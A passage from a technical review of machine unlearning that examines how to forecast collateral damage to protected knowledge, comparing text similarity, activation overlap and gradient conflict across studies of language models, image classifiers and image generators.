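With γ = 3, the multiplier is 5.9 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 for a probability of 0.1. UNDIAL therefore concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently and gives little weight to the unlikely tokens that Wang and colleagues blamed for much of the damage from gradient ascent. A developer would also need to reweight the forget gradient before using it to forecast UNDIAL's effects.

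### How damage falls with distance

Su, Shah and Le measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Dividing the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before gives a ratio of 1 if perplexity has not changed.

For Llama under gradient ascent, the ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 on passages from other topics. The logarithms of these ratios give rises in loss of 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88 per token. Damage fell with distance from the forget set, but loss on passages from other topics still rose more than half as much as loss on the forget set.

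Accuracy on multiple-choice questions gave the same order, falling by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic outside it, and 2.9 on other topics. Most of the decline in damage came just outside the forget set, and the same topic and other topics differed by only 0.7 points. Perplexity may therefore exaggerate how much a topic boundary matters for answering questions.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger set of questions. They extracted 584 topics from the biosecurity part of WMDP, used another sentence encoder to find up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five questions per article. Removing duplicates left 352,961 questions, which they used to test Llama3-8B-Instruct and versions of it unlearned by eight methods. All eight methods reduced accuracy most on topics near the target,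 but they also reduced it on distant topics. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on the closest new ones.

Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance after Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), but it fell steeply and stayed low at every distance after gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget data with descent on the protected data. Text similarity would therefore be much less useful for deciding which knowledge to protect from gradient difference than from ELM. Because the researchers used released models, these differences may come partly from the settings the models' developers chose.

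Text distance can also be a poor measure of meaning. In the RippleBench data, the seven articles closest to "Agent Orange", a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include an album of that name, a food dye and the colour orange. People asked which of two articles was closer to a topic agreed with the distance ranking 85–97% of the time when one article was near and the other far, but only at chance level when both were far. Distance therefore separates related from unrelated material better than it orders the unrelated material.

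### What the predictor predicts

The predictor of Su, Shah and Le estimates the rise in log perplexity on an evaluation set divided by the rise on the forget set. Log perplexity is the average loss, so this ratio measures how much protected loss rises per unit rise in forget loss over a whole run. Calculated from the averages for Llama, the ratio is about 0.81 when the evaluation set is on the same topic as the forget set and 0.54 when it is on another topic.

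The first-order forecast of this ratio is (f·e)/(f·f), where e is the gradient on the evaluation set. The predictor learns from past runs how the ratio varies with the texts, so it can estimate the ratio without computing either gradient.

Dividing by the rise in forget loss can magnify errors when that rise is small. An error of 0.02 in the rise in loss on the evaluation set changes the ratio by 0.2 if the forget loss rises by 0.1, but by only about 0.01 if it rises by 1.65. This may be one reason why NPO, which slows down as the model forgets, was the hardest method to forecast.

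Each case in the predictor's data pairs one forget set with one evaluation set and has 80 features. Some features measure properties of a single set, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its vocabulary and how tightly its embeddings cluster. Others compare the two sets, for example by the ratio of their average word counts or the distance between their centroids (the averages of their passages' embeddings).

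The researchers tried three ways of turning features into a forecast:

- **Ridge regression** adds up the features with a weight for each, and penalises large weights.
- **A random forest** averages the forecasts of many decision trees.
- **XGBoost** builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

They forecast the ratios for each of nine topics after training on the other eight. They reserved the tenth topic, with ten forget sets, for a final test. The table gives R², the share of variation in the ratio that the forecasts explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

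| Model and method | Best R² across nine topics | R² of the same regressor on the tenth topic | Range of all three regressors on the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 (random forest) | 0.57 | 0.57–0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 (XGBoost) | 0.56 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 (XGBoost) | 0.82 | 0.61–0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 (random forest) | 0.50 | 0.26–0.75 |
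| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 (random forest) | 0.51 | 0.39–0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 (XGBoost) | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |

A developer would have to choose a regressor before seeing the results for a new topic, so the middle column best indicates how the predictor would perform in practice. In that column, the predictor explained more than 80% of the variation under UNDIAL and at least half under the other methods. These results are good for a predictor that uses no information from the model, but they depend on a single topic.

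Some of the variation may have been easy to predict. For gradient ascent on Llama, the random forest's R² and typical error of 0.062 imply that the ratio had a standard deviation of about 0.14 across the nine topics. The ratio differs by about 0.27 between the same topic and other topics, nearly twice that standard deviation. If the data mix both kinds of evaluation set, much of a predictor's R² could come from recognising which passages share a topic with the forget set. Scoring the two kinds separately would show how well it predicts differences within each kind.

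### Distance between the centroids

In the ridge regression, the distance between the two centroids had the strongest effect, and damage was smaller when they were farther apart. The distance coefficient was 33 times its standard error, compared with 20 times for the next strongest feature, the typical length of the forget passages. Features that described only the evaluation set mattered less.

The smaller coefficients are hard to interpret because many of the features overlap. For example, variation in word count and variation in character length measure almost the same property of the forget set, but their coefficients are −0.050 and 0.044. The two largely cancel, so neither means much alone. Similar caution applies to the finding that forget sets with many closely matching passages did more damage. This finding seems to contradict Patil and colleagues, who found more damage from forget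 sets with widely spread activations, but they used the target model's own activations and did not divide damage by forgetting.

To test more directly how much the centroids matter, the researchers trained a second predictor on Llama with only the centroid features. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which compare the predicted order of damage with the observed order.

| Method | Centroid features only | All features |
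|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.426 | 0.541 |
| NPO | 0.353 | 0.557 |
| UNDIAL | 0.597 | 0.591 |

For UNDIAL, the other features added nothing. For gradient ascent and NPO they helped, so the forecast depended on more than distance.

These correlations are much lower than others in the same paper. Su, Shah and Le also report that their best predictor, again forecasting topics left out of training, reached 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. The 0.93 could come from Qwen, which the centroid test did not cover, but the UNDIAL range includes both models, so Qwen cannot explain that difference. The paper names the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the centroid test, which may not be the version in the main results, but such a large difference between two versions would be surprising.

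The R² values fit the higher figures better. An R² of 0.82 requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.90 between forecast and outcome, which in normally distributed data would usually give a rank correlation of about 0.89. The higher figures may combine all topics while the lower ones average the correlations within each topic, which would explain the difference. When topics are combined, a predictor can score well by predicting which topics cause more damage overall, even if it ranks the sets within each topic poorly.

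The numbers are not enough to confirm this explanation, but the difference matters in practice. A developer might get a ranking with a correlation close to the higher figures when choosing between requests on different subjects, but could be relying on a correlation of only 0.5 or 0.6 when choosing between versions of the same request. The centroid comparison is informative under either reading if the researchers calculated both of its columns the same way.

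### The cost of learning from past runs

The features take little computing power, but training the predictor requires examples of damage. Su, Shah and Le ran unlearning 100 times for each combination of model and method, producing about 1.5 terabytes of saved models per combination. A developer with a single deletion request could compute the gradients for the forget and protected data with far less computation and storage.

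Reusing a predictor across models would avoid repeating this work for each one. Rinberg and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They found that the relationship between damage and distance was nearly identical across four model families for ELM, and across the two they tested for RMU. But for NPO, the best R² was 0.82 on Llama and only 0.53 on Qwen, so the texts predicted damage less well on Qwen. A predictor could also need new training data when the length of the unlearning run changes, because accuracy dropped sharply and then partly recovered during ELM, but declined steadily during RMU.

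A developer can rank evaluation sets by their distance from the forget set, which requires no past runs. The centroid-only results give a rough idea of how well this would work, although those forecasts still came from trained regressors.

Past updates can also provide a baseline that ignores similarity. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) predicts which examples a language model will start to get wrong after an update. It trains an encoder so that the inner product of two examples' representations indicates whether learning the first will cause the model to forget the second. It then adds the log odds that the second example was forgotten in past updates. An example forgotten in 10 of 100 updates starts with a score of −2.2, whatever the new update contains. A predictor of unlearning damage should likewise have to beat a baseline that uses each evaluation set's average damage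 in past runs, because some texts may be easily damaged whatever the model unlearns.

### Text against gradients

Su, Shah and Le did not use gradient features, so their results do not show whether gradients would have predicted damage better. The closest direct comparison is Jin and Ren's later work on ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo-1B. Forgetting barely correlated with gradient similarity, similarity in wording (−0.049) or similarity between text representations (0.021), so this comparison does not favour either approach.

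Several differences could explain why text worked so much better as a predictor in *PreUnlearn*. Su, Shah and Le averaged over sets of 50 passages, while Jin and Ren tried to predict the forgetting of individual documents. Forget and evaluation passages on the same topic are also clearly related, whereas a fine-tuning task such as summarisation may have little in common with any particular document. Finally, Su, Shah and Le combined 80 features in a regressor, while Jin and Ren tested the correlation of one measure at a time.

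Training a predictor on text features helped in Jin and Ren's experiments, but it generalised less well than a simpler method. Jin and Ren trained a sentence-embedding model on past forgetting and compared it with a formula that adds one number for the task to one number for the document. On new tasks similar to the old ones, the two methods had nearly the same error for OLMo-1B. On different kinds of task, the embedding model's error was higher than the formula's, by 26% for OLMo-1B and about 6% for three other models. But the formula had an advantage because it used measurements of forgetting on 30 documents after training on the new task.

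That advantage suggests another alternative to gradients, which is to start unlearning and measure the damage early. Jin and Ren tried this in fine-tuning. They measured forgetting after the first 10% of steps, then used the forecasts to choose old documents to include in training. In three settings this reduced forgetting significantly more than choosing documents at random. Choosing them by gradient products was no better than choosing at random. But an early measurement could miss damage that comes later, as it would have in Kim and colleagues' run with never-learned facts.

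Gradients would be most useful where text distance predicts damage wrongly or not at all. Kim and colleagues provide one such case. Sharing an author with the forgotten facts hardly increased the damage, although a sentence encoder would probably have placed facts about the same author close together. The private records in the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues may be another case. Gradient products predicted forgetting there, but a sentence encoder, which the researchers did not test, might have barely separated the records because they all had the same question format.

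The *PreUnlearn* data would allow a fairer comparison between gradients and text similarity. A researcher could compute (f·e)/(f·f) on the original model for the same pairs of sets, replacing the raw forget gradient with the optimizer's step because Su, Shah and Le used a variant of Adam. Adding this forecast to the 80 text features would show whether it improved predictions for unseen topics. A harder test would compare evaluation sets at similar distances from the forget set, where the gradient would have to predict differences in damage that text distance cannot explain. The test should also include other formats, because all the WikiText passages are encyclopedia prose. Kim, Jung and colleagues found that gradients depend heavily on answer format, which may have little effect on embeddings from a sentence encoder trained to capture meaning.

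## Whether overlapping representations cause the damage

Damage tends to be worst near the forget set, whether researchers measure distance in text, as in *PreUnlearn*, or in activations. That pattern alone doesn't show that overlap causes the damage, because forget sets with more overlap usually differ in other ways too. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* sorted training images by how far their activations lay from the average, then took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. It scored entanglement as the spread of activations within the forget and protected sets relative to the distance between the sets' averages. Every unlearning method it tested did worse when entanglement was high. But images close to the average may also be more typical of their class, and that alone could change how hard they are to unlearn.

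Two later studies provide stronger evidence. One derives the effect of overlap exactly in simple models, and the other changes the overlap inside the model while keeping the data the same.

### One ascent step in linear regression

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, start with linear regression, which predicts a number as the inner product w·x of a list of weights w and an input x. Let u be the input of the one example to forget, and let r be the model's error on it, the prediction minus the correct value. If the loss is half the squared error, the forget gradient is ru. An ascent step of size h adds hru to the weights, so the prediction at any other input x changes by

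h·r·(u·x).

The prediction for x stays the same if x is perpendicular to u, and moves more the more closely x aligns with u. The same calculation applies to the output layer of a neural network if the earlier layers stay fixed. The inputs are then the activations entering the output layer, and u·x is the activation overlap.

Each step also multiplies the forget error by 1 + h(u·u), so the error and its effects elsewhere grow exponentially. Suppose u and x have length 1 and h is 0.1. After ten steps, the forget error is 2.6 times its original size. The prediction at x has moved by 1.27r if the cosine between the inputs is 0.8, and by 0.64r if it is 0.4.

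Dolgova and Stich use this to calculate the expected damage. They assume that the data follow a linear rule plus random noise with variance σ², and that the number of training examples, n, is large. They then compare the squared error on a protected example after unlearning with the error of a model retrained without the forget example. On average, the unlearned model's squared error is higher by

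(u·x)²·c·σ²,

plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The factor c depends on the length of u, the step size and the number of steps, but not on x. In the example c is about 2.5, so the extra error is 1.6σ² at a cosine of 0.8 and 0.4σ² at a cosine of 0.4. Halving the overlap reduces the expected damage to a quarter. Because the overlap is squared, an input with a cosine of −0.8 suffers as much as one with a cosine of 0.8.

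Activation overlap and gradient conflict give different forecasts in this model. If s is the model's error on the protected example, the protected gradient is sx and the gradient product is r·s·(u·x). This is the earlier activation-times-error formula, with r and s as the error signals. In a fitted linear model with many examples, the errors on two different examples are almost uncorrelated, so the gradient product is positive about as often as it is negative and averages close to zero.

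The expected damage comes mainly from the curvature of the loss. If the current error on a protected example is s (prediction minus target) and unlearning shifts the prediction by δ, half the squared error changes by sδ + ½δ². The slope term, sδ, can be positive or negative and nearly cancels on average. The curvature term, ½δ², always increases the error, and it outweighs the slope term once the size of δ is more than twice that of s. The gradient product therefore predicts which protected examples will get worse after one small step, while the squared overlap ranks them by expected damage after a long run.

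### Random labels and training on protected data

Another unlearning method, random labelling, trains the model on the forget examples with random labels. Dolgova and Stich analyse it for logistic regression, which converts w·x, called the logit, into the probability of one of two classes. Each forget example gets a new label by coin flip at every step. They assume that the model has at least as many weights as training examples and fits all its training targets exactly.

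With one forget example and no weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights during training), the logit of a protected example differs from its value in the retrained model by

(u·x)/(u·u) × the change in the forget example's logit.

This has the same form as the shift a fact editor causes in the output for a similar key. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and unlearning lowers the forget logit from 4 to 0. The logit of a protected example then falls from 3 to 1, and the probability of its correct class from 0.95 to 0.73. The relationship holds exactly after any number of steps. With several forget examples, the projection of x onto the span of their inputs replaces the single ratio. Weight decay also shrinks every logit. If random labelling with weight decay runs to convergence, the model gives both classes a probability of 50% for every input.

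Many unlearning methods also train on protected data to prevent this kind of damage. Dolgova and Stich prove that if random labelling trains on every protected example as well, its average predictions on those examples converge to the retrained model's as weight decay approaches zero. But a new input can still have a component along the forget data, and the predictions for it can remain wrong. This may partly explain why Ko and colleagues kept finding new failures after adding the old ones to the protected set.

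### The same effect in image classifiers

In neural networks, the activations change during unlearning, so the formulas are no longer exact. Dolgova and Stich therefore tested whether damage still increased with similarity to the forget set. They measured similarity using the activations just before the output layer. They made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9. Under both gradient ascent and random labelling, digits whose activations were closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining.

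In their main experiments, Dolgova and Stich trained a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, then deleted half of the training photographs of couches. The table compares retraining with gradient ascent, random labelling, influence unlearning, which uses curvature to estimate how a deletion would change the weights, and their own method, Local Teacher Distillation.

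| Accuracy (%) | Deleted couches | All protected images | Protected couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labelling | 73.2 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, accuracy on all protected images was only 1.3 points below retraining, but the model misclassified a third of the protected couches. It did slightly worse on them than on the deleted couches, so the method hardly distinguished between the two. Dolgova and Stich repeated the test on five other classes, and gradient ascent left accuracy on protected images of the affected class 28 to 43 points below retraining.

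These figures are rates. By count, most of the additional errors were on images of other classes, not couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the protected set contained 250 couches among 49,750 images. After gradient ascent, the model misclassified about 650 more protected images than it did after retraining, and only about 80 of those were couches. A developer who protected only couches would have missed most of the damage.

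Using retraining as the reference changes what counts as damage. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, the model recognised only 16.0% of new couches after gradient ascent. Retraining caused nearly the same loss, with the retrained model recognising 17.8%, because it had seen few couches. On the protected couches, however, the retrained model reached 98.8%, compared with 32.4% after gradient ascent. Most studies of language models compare the unlearned model with the original, so they can't separate unnecessary damage from losses that retraining would also cause.

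The results were less consistent for a small vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers. When Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the images of the digit 9, gradient ascent left accuracy at 100% on both the deleted and the protected images, so it caused no damage but also no forgetting. When they deleted 90%, gradient ascent damaged the whole model. Average accuracy was 54% on all protected images and 36% on protected images of 9, with large differences between runs. In the same test, the damage from random labelling was much more localized, with accuracy of 99.6% on all protected images and 36.3% on protected images of 9.

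### Overlap, gradients and training targets

Dolgova and Stich did not compare the gradients of forget and protected examples, so their experiments can't separate activation overlap from gradient conflict. A protected couch looks similar to the deleted couches and has the same label, so its activations and error signals are probably both similar to theirs, which would make the gradient product positive.

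The digits are a better test because similar-looking digits have different labels. Suppose the model assigns a 9 probabilities of 0.9 for "9" and 0.1 for "4", and does the reverse for a similar-looking 4. The error signals for the two images are exactly opposite. If their activations overlap, the gradient product in the output layer is negative, because a step that makes the model more likely to label the 9 as a 4 also makes it more confident about the 4. Gradient ascent should therefore help the 4 at first, yet the digits most similar to 9 lost the most accuracy. Gradients in earlier layers, or later in the run, might explain the loss, but the initial conflict in the output layer probably would not have predicted it.

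Damage also depends on what a method trains the model to predict for the forget set. Local Teacher Distillation replaces random labels with the predictions of a small network, the teacher, trained only on the 1,000 protected images most similar to the deleted ones. Because the teacher was not trained on the deleted images, its predictions approximate those of a retrained model. Local Teacher Distillation starts from the same model and forget set as the other methods, and so with the same overlap, but it damages protected couches much less than gradient ascent does.

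To isolate the effect of these targets, Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on random or dissimilar protected images instead. The final model's accuracy on protected couches stayed between 96% and 98%, but accuracy on new couches fell from 43.0% to about 38%. This fits their theory that training on protected examples repairs those examples but not similar ones. However, the five runs varied enough that the drop could be due to chance.

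In the same study, Dolgova and Stich used a test that comes close to forecasting the damage. They took one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the original model, then measured how much accuracy fell at each level of similarity to the forget set. Accuracy fell disproportionately more on the most similar images, and they used this result to choose how many images the teacher should learn from. The test requires only one forget gradient and a forward pass over the protected data, and it captures any curvature that affects that step. They did not check how well the drops after one step predicted the damage at the end of a full run.

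### Six models with different degrees of separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied how much the model's representations overlapped and kept the data fixed. They used the training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Selective Gradient Masking, which restricts chosen knowledge to a small group of weights. Selective Gradient Masking is a variant of the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls where a network learns something by blocking parts of the gradient for particular training examples.

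The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In each of a model's 16 layers, they reserved a small biology subnetwork, made up of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward block. Selective Gradient Masking then treated the articles in three ways:

- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, changed only the biology subnetwork.
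- For a random 10% of the other articles, training switched the biology subnetwork off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.
- The remaining articles changed all the weights as usual.

One model had only ordinary training. The others were trained with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or throughout. Wybitul and colleagues kept the biology subnetwork in the finished models and ran the unlearning methods without any information about it.

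To measure separation, they averaged the final-layer activations for each test passage and scaled the result to length 1. They then compared the biology passages with the others using the entanglement score from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* and two statistical distances between groups of points. By all three measures, biology moved away from the protected topics as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared the protected topics with medicine, chemistry and earth science, which masking had treated the same way. Separation between those groups grew only a quarter to a third as much.

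They applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** is gradient difference with the token weights that Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed, which favour tokens the model predicts confidently.
- **Weight divergence regularisation** trains on protected articles while pushing the weights away from their original values. Its updates never use the biology articles.
- **RMU** disrupts the model's activations on biology articles, as in the tests by Ko and colleagues.

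Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. They stopped a run soon after the biology loss passed that of a model trained without biology articles, because a further rise would mean general degradation. To compare methods at the same amount of forgetting, they measured how much the protected loss had risen when the biology loss had risen by 0.4. An increase of 0.4 divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.5.

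| Unlearning method | Protected cost in the ordinary model, relative to the most separated models | How consistent was the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | The three models with the most masking did better than the other three |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | The models' error ranges overlapped |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models |

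The fourfold difference under RMU is small in absolute terms because RMU's protected losses were about a hundred times smaller than those under weight divergence regularisation.

The researchers also tested knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods did not train on. Weighted gradient ascent again damaged the ordinary model about four times as much as the most separated ones. The order was the same under weight divergence regularisation, though the error ranges overlapped, and there was no clear order under RMU. Under weighted ascent, separation therefore also reduced damage to related knowledge that the method did nothing to protect.

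### What the experiment establishes about cause

When researchers compare different forget sets, as Patil and colleagues did, the sets with more overlap may also be less familiar to the model or more varied, and either difference could cause the damage. Wybitul and colleagues gave every model the same biology articles, protected articles and range of unlearning settings, and they chose how much masking each model received. No property of the data could therefore have produced both the overlap and the damage. The difference in damage must have come from the change in training or from chance differences between training runs.

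It is less certain that overlapping activations cause the damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the altered training may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. A likely one is where the models store biology. Masking lets biology articles change only a few weights, so the forget gradient may fall mainly on weights that protected knowledge hardly uses. The masked models might therefore suffer less damage because their gradients conflict less, and the separation in their final activations might be only a by-product.

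Wybitul and colleagues did not compare forget and protected gradients, so they cannot test this explanation. The effect was weakest for weight divergence regularisation, the only one of the three methods whose updates don't use the forget data. One would expect this if gradient conflict were responsible, but activation overlap could also produce it. Computing the gradient product in all six models, separately for the biology subnetwork and the other weights, would show whether conflict fell along with entanglement. Separating the two causes would require models in which one changed and the other did not.

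The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking. The five seeds varied only the unlearning runs, so the error ranges do not include differences between training runs. Even if masking had no effect, the three models with the most masking would all do better than the other three by chance in one experiment out of 20. The models also started with different losses, so the researchers measured the rise from each model's own starting point. But if masking had left a model with less biology knowledge, the same rise of 0.4 could represent a different amount of forgetting.

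### From a cause to a forecast

Even if overlap causes damage, an overlap score from an ordinary model may not predict how much damage unlearning will do. Wybitul and colleagues studied one broad topic in small models and created most of the variation in overlap through special training. A developer usually has one finished model and wants to compare forget sets or protected topics within it. Overlap may vary less there, and familiarity, answer format and other causes of damage also vary. Dolgova and Stich compared examples within one model and found that the more similar ones were damaged more, but they tested only image classifiers and mostly deleted parts of a single class. *What Should LLMs Forget* found a similar pattern in language models but did not use a retrained model to identify unnecessary damage.

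The closest test of whether an overlap score predicts damage comes from image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured overlap in Stable Diffusion before removing concepts such as "dog" and "castle". Their score is the share of a concept's activations that lie within a set distance of the activations for related concepts. They based this distance on the typical spread of the concept's own activations, so the score does not depend on the activations' overall scale.

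For STEREO, a method that removes concepts aggressively, damage rose steadily with the overlap score. Removing "castle", which had an overlap of 0.27, left a score of 32.0 for preserving related concepts, while removing "dog", which had an overlap of 0.89, left a score of 1.8. The overlap scores came from the original model, so this result is closer to a forecast than either of the other studies. It is still a correlation between concepts that differ in many ways. In the main set of five, the four animals had overlaps between 0.77 and 0.89, so nearly all the variation in overlap came from "castle".

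The choice of method made a larger difference than the choice of concept. Averaged over the same five concepts, the preservation score was 18.0 for STEREO and 85.1 for SEOT, a gentler method. But SEOT also let the removed concept reappear when given indirect prompts, such as a request for a jockey at a racetrack after the removal of "horse". On average, such prompts recovered the concept 24.5% of the time with SEOT, compared with 3.5% with STEREO. An overlap score can therefore help a developer compare concepts under one method, but predicting the damage also requires information about the method and how thoroughly it removes the target.

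## When gradient conflict makes some damage unavoidable

A careful method can avoid some of the damage that gradient ascent causes, but the gradients limit how much. If f and p point in almost the same direction, any small step that raises the forget loss quickly will also raise the protected loss. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen and colleagues turn this limit into a test that a developer can run on the two gradients before taking a step.

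### The least costly step

Chen and colleagues fix how much forgetting a step must achieve, then look for the step that does the least harm. Let d be the change in the weights, Q the required rise in the forget loss and R the longest step allowed. Writing ‖d‖ for the length of d, the problem is to

minimise p·d, subject to f·d ≥ Q and ‖d‖ ≤ R.

Limiting the step's length keeps the first-order prediction accurate. A step of length R raises the forget loss most when it points along f. That increase is R‖f‖, so Q cannot exceed R‖f‖.

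They call the inner product κ = f·p the hardness of the problem. For gradients of fixed length, a higher κ never lowers the minimum cost. Two thresholds divide the possible values of κ into three ranges:

κ₁ = −Q‖p‖/R and κ₂ = √(‖f‖²‖p‖² − Q²‖p‖²/R²).

- **κ at or below κ₁:** Ordinary training on the protected data already raises the forget loss by at least Q, so the best step simply follows −p.
- **κ between κ₁ and κ₂:** Training on the protected data alone would not cause enough forgetting. The best step also moves along f, but it does not have to raise the protected loss.
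- **κ above κ₂:** Every step that causes enough forgetting also raises the protected loss.

In the last case, Theorem 4.4, they show that no step of length R or less can satisfy both f·d ≥ Q and p·d ≤ 0 if and only if κ > κ₂.

The thresholds are easier to interpret as cosines. Let c be the cosine between f and p, and let q = Q/(R‖f‖) be the required forgetting as a share of the most that a step of length R can achieve. Dividing κ₁ and κ₂ by ‖f‖‖p‖ gives the thresholds for c, which are −q and √(1 − q²). If a developer requires half the maximum (q = 0.5), damage is unavoidable when c is above 0.87.

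The length of p has cancelled out, so the test shows whether damage is avoidable but not how large it would be.

### How much forgetting comes free

The forget gradient f has a part along p, of length c‖f‖, and a part perpendicular to p, of length √(1 − c²)‖f‖. To first order, a step leaves the protected loss unchanged only if it is perpendicular to p, so only the perpendicular part of f contributes to forgetting. The best such step follows that part and achieves √(1 − c²) of the forgetting that a step of the same length along f would.

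| Cosine between f and p | Share of forgetting kept | Steps needed to match one ascent step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

In the two-weight example, f = (3, 1) and p = (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.71. Removing the part of f along p leaves (2, −1), and a step in that direction keeps 71% of the forgetting from an ascent step of the same length. The equal mix of ascent and descent took the same direction, but its step was only about a third as long as the ascent step, so the forget loss rose only a quarter as fast. For the other candidate forget set, with gradient (1, 3) and a cosine of 0.99, an equally long step would keep only 14%.

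Requiring more forgetting can make a harmless step impossible, as the next table shows for a cosine of 0.8. The last column gives the lowest achievable change in the protected loss, as a percentage of R‖p‖, the largest rise that a step of length R could cause.

| Required share of the maximum forgetting (q) | Cosine above which damage is unavoidable | Lowest change in protected loss at a cosine of 0.8 |
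|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | −33% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −12% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | +13% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | +46% |
| 1.0 | 0 | +80% |

With the same model and data, a developer can avoid damage when requiring 50% of the maximum but not when requiring 70%. Whether damage is unavoidable therefore depends on the chosen Q and R. Unless f and p point in exactly the same direction, the developer can always meet a small enough requirement without damage, and so could require less forgetting per step and take more steps. If the gradients never changed, this would allow any amount of forgetting without damage.

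Protecting individual facts leaves less room for forgetting than protecting their average. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) notes that a step perpendicular to a whole group of protected gradients can still produce forgetting unless f lies entirely within their span. Suppose ten protected facts have perpendicular gradients of equal length, five with a cosine of 0.3 with f and five with a cosine of −0.3. Their average has no conflict with f, so the test on the average would allow a plain ascent step. But a step perpendicular to all ten gradients keeps only 32% of the forgetting. A step that harms none of the facts can keep 74%, because it can also move in directions that benefit the five with negative cosines.

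### Conflicts that cancel in the total

Conflicts can also cancel between different parts of a single layer's gradient. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* looks for these conflicts by splitting the gradient matrix into components using singular value decomposition. Each component links one pattern of input activations, v, to one pattern of outputs, and its singular value measures its strength.

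The paper decomposes the combined gradient P − F, which a method uses when it trains for forgetting and protection together. Here F and P are the layer's gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and protected data. For each input pattern v, the paper compares Fv with Pv, the parts of the two gradients that act on that pattern. It calls the conflict significant when the cosine between Fv and Pv exceeds the shorter vector's length divided by the longer vector's length.

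This threshold follows from the direction of the combined step, which is Fv − Pv. To first order, the step changes the two losses in proportion to:

- **Forget loss:** ‖Fv‖² − Fv·Pv
- **Protected loss:** Fv·Pv − ‖Pv‖²

Above the threshold, both expressions have the same sign. If Fv is longer, both losses rise, so the model loses protected knowledge as it forgets. If Pv is longer, both losses fall, and the step restores some of what the model should forget. The threshold is 0.5 when one part is twice as long as the other and 0.1 when it is ten times as long. If the lengths are equal, the threshold is 1 and the conflict is never significant.

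The same calculation applies to whole gradients. In the two-weight example, the ratio of lengths and the cosine are both 0.71, exactly at the threshold, so the equal mix left the protected loss unchanged to first order.

Suppose a layer has two input patterns that affect separate outputs. F has entries of 3 and 4 for these patterns, and P has entries of 2 and −1.5. Their inner product is 6 − 6 = 0, so the gradients look compatible. But for the first pattern alone, their cosine is 1, which is above the threshold of 2/3. The table shows the first-order effects of three updates, as multiples of the step size.

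| Update | Change in forget loss | Change in protected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Combined step | +25 | −6.25 |
| Combined step without the first pattern | +22 | −8.25 |
| Equal movement on both patterns | +7 | +0.5 |

The conflict does little harm in the combined step because the first component is weak. The conflict matters more under Muon, an optimizer that gives every singular component the same strength. Muon would move the components equally, as in the last row, and raise the protected loss even though the total product is zero.

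*Spectral Saliency* removes the weakest components because a small singular value can mean that Fv and Pv nearly cancel. The paper proves that if the singular value is at most a third of the sum of their lengths, the cosine between them is at least 0.78. But a high cosine does not always mean significant conflict. If Fv and Pv both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the singular value is 0.63, which is less than a third of the sum of their lengths. The step along that component still raises the forget loss and lowers the protected loss, so removing it would lose progress on both.

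The paper describes the trade-off in a conflicting component as unavoidable, but it is unavoidable only for movement along that component. A different output pattern for the same input could be perpendicular to Pv and still cause some forgetting. Chen and colleagues' theorem is stronger in this respect because it covers every possible step of a given length.

### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues tested their measure on a ResNet-20 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. They started with one whole class as the forget set, then replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it with images drawn at random from the rest of the training data. Replacing more images made the forget set more similar to the protected set.

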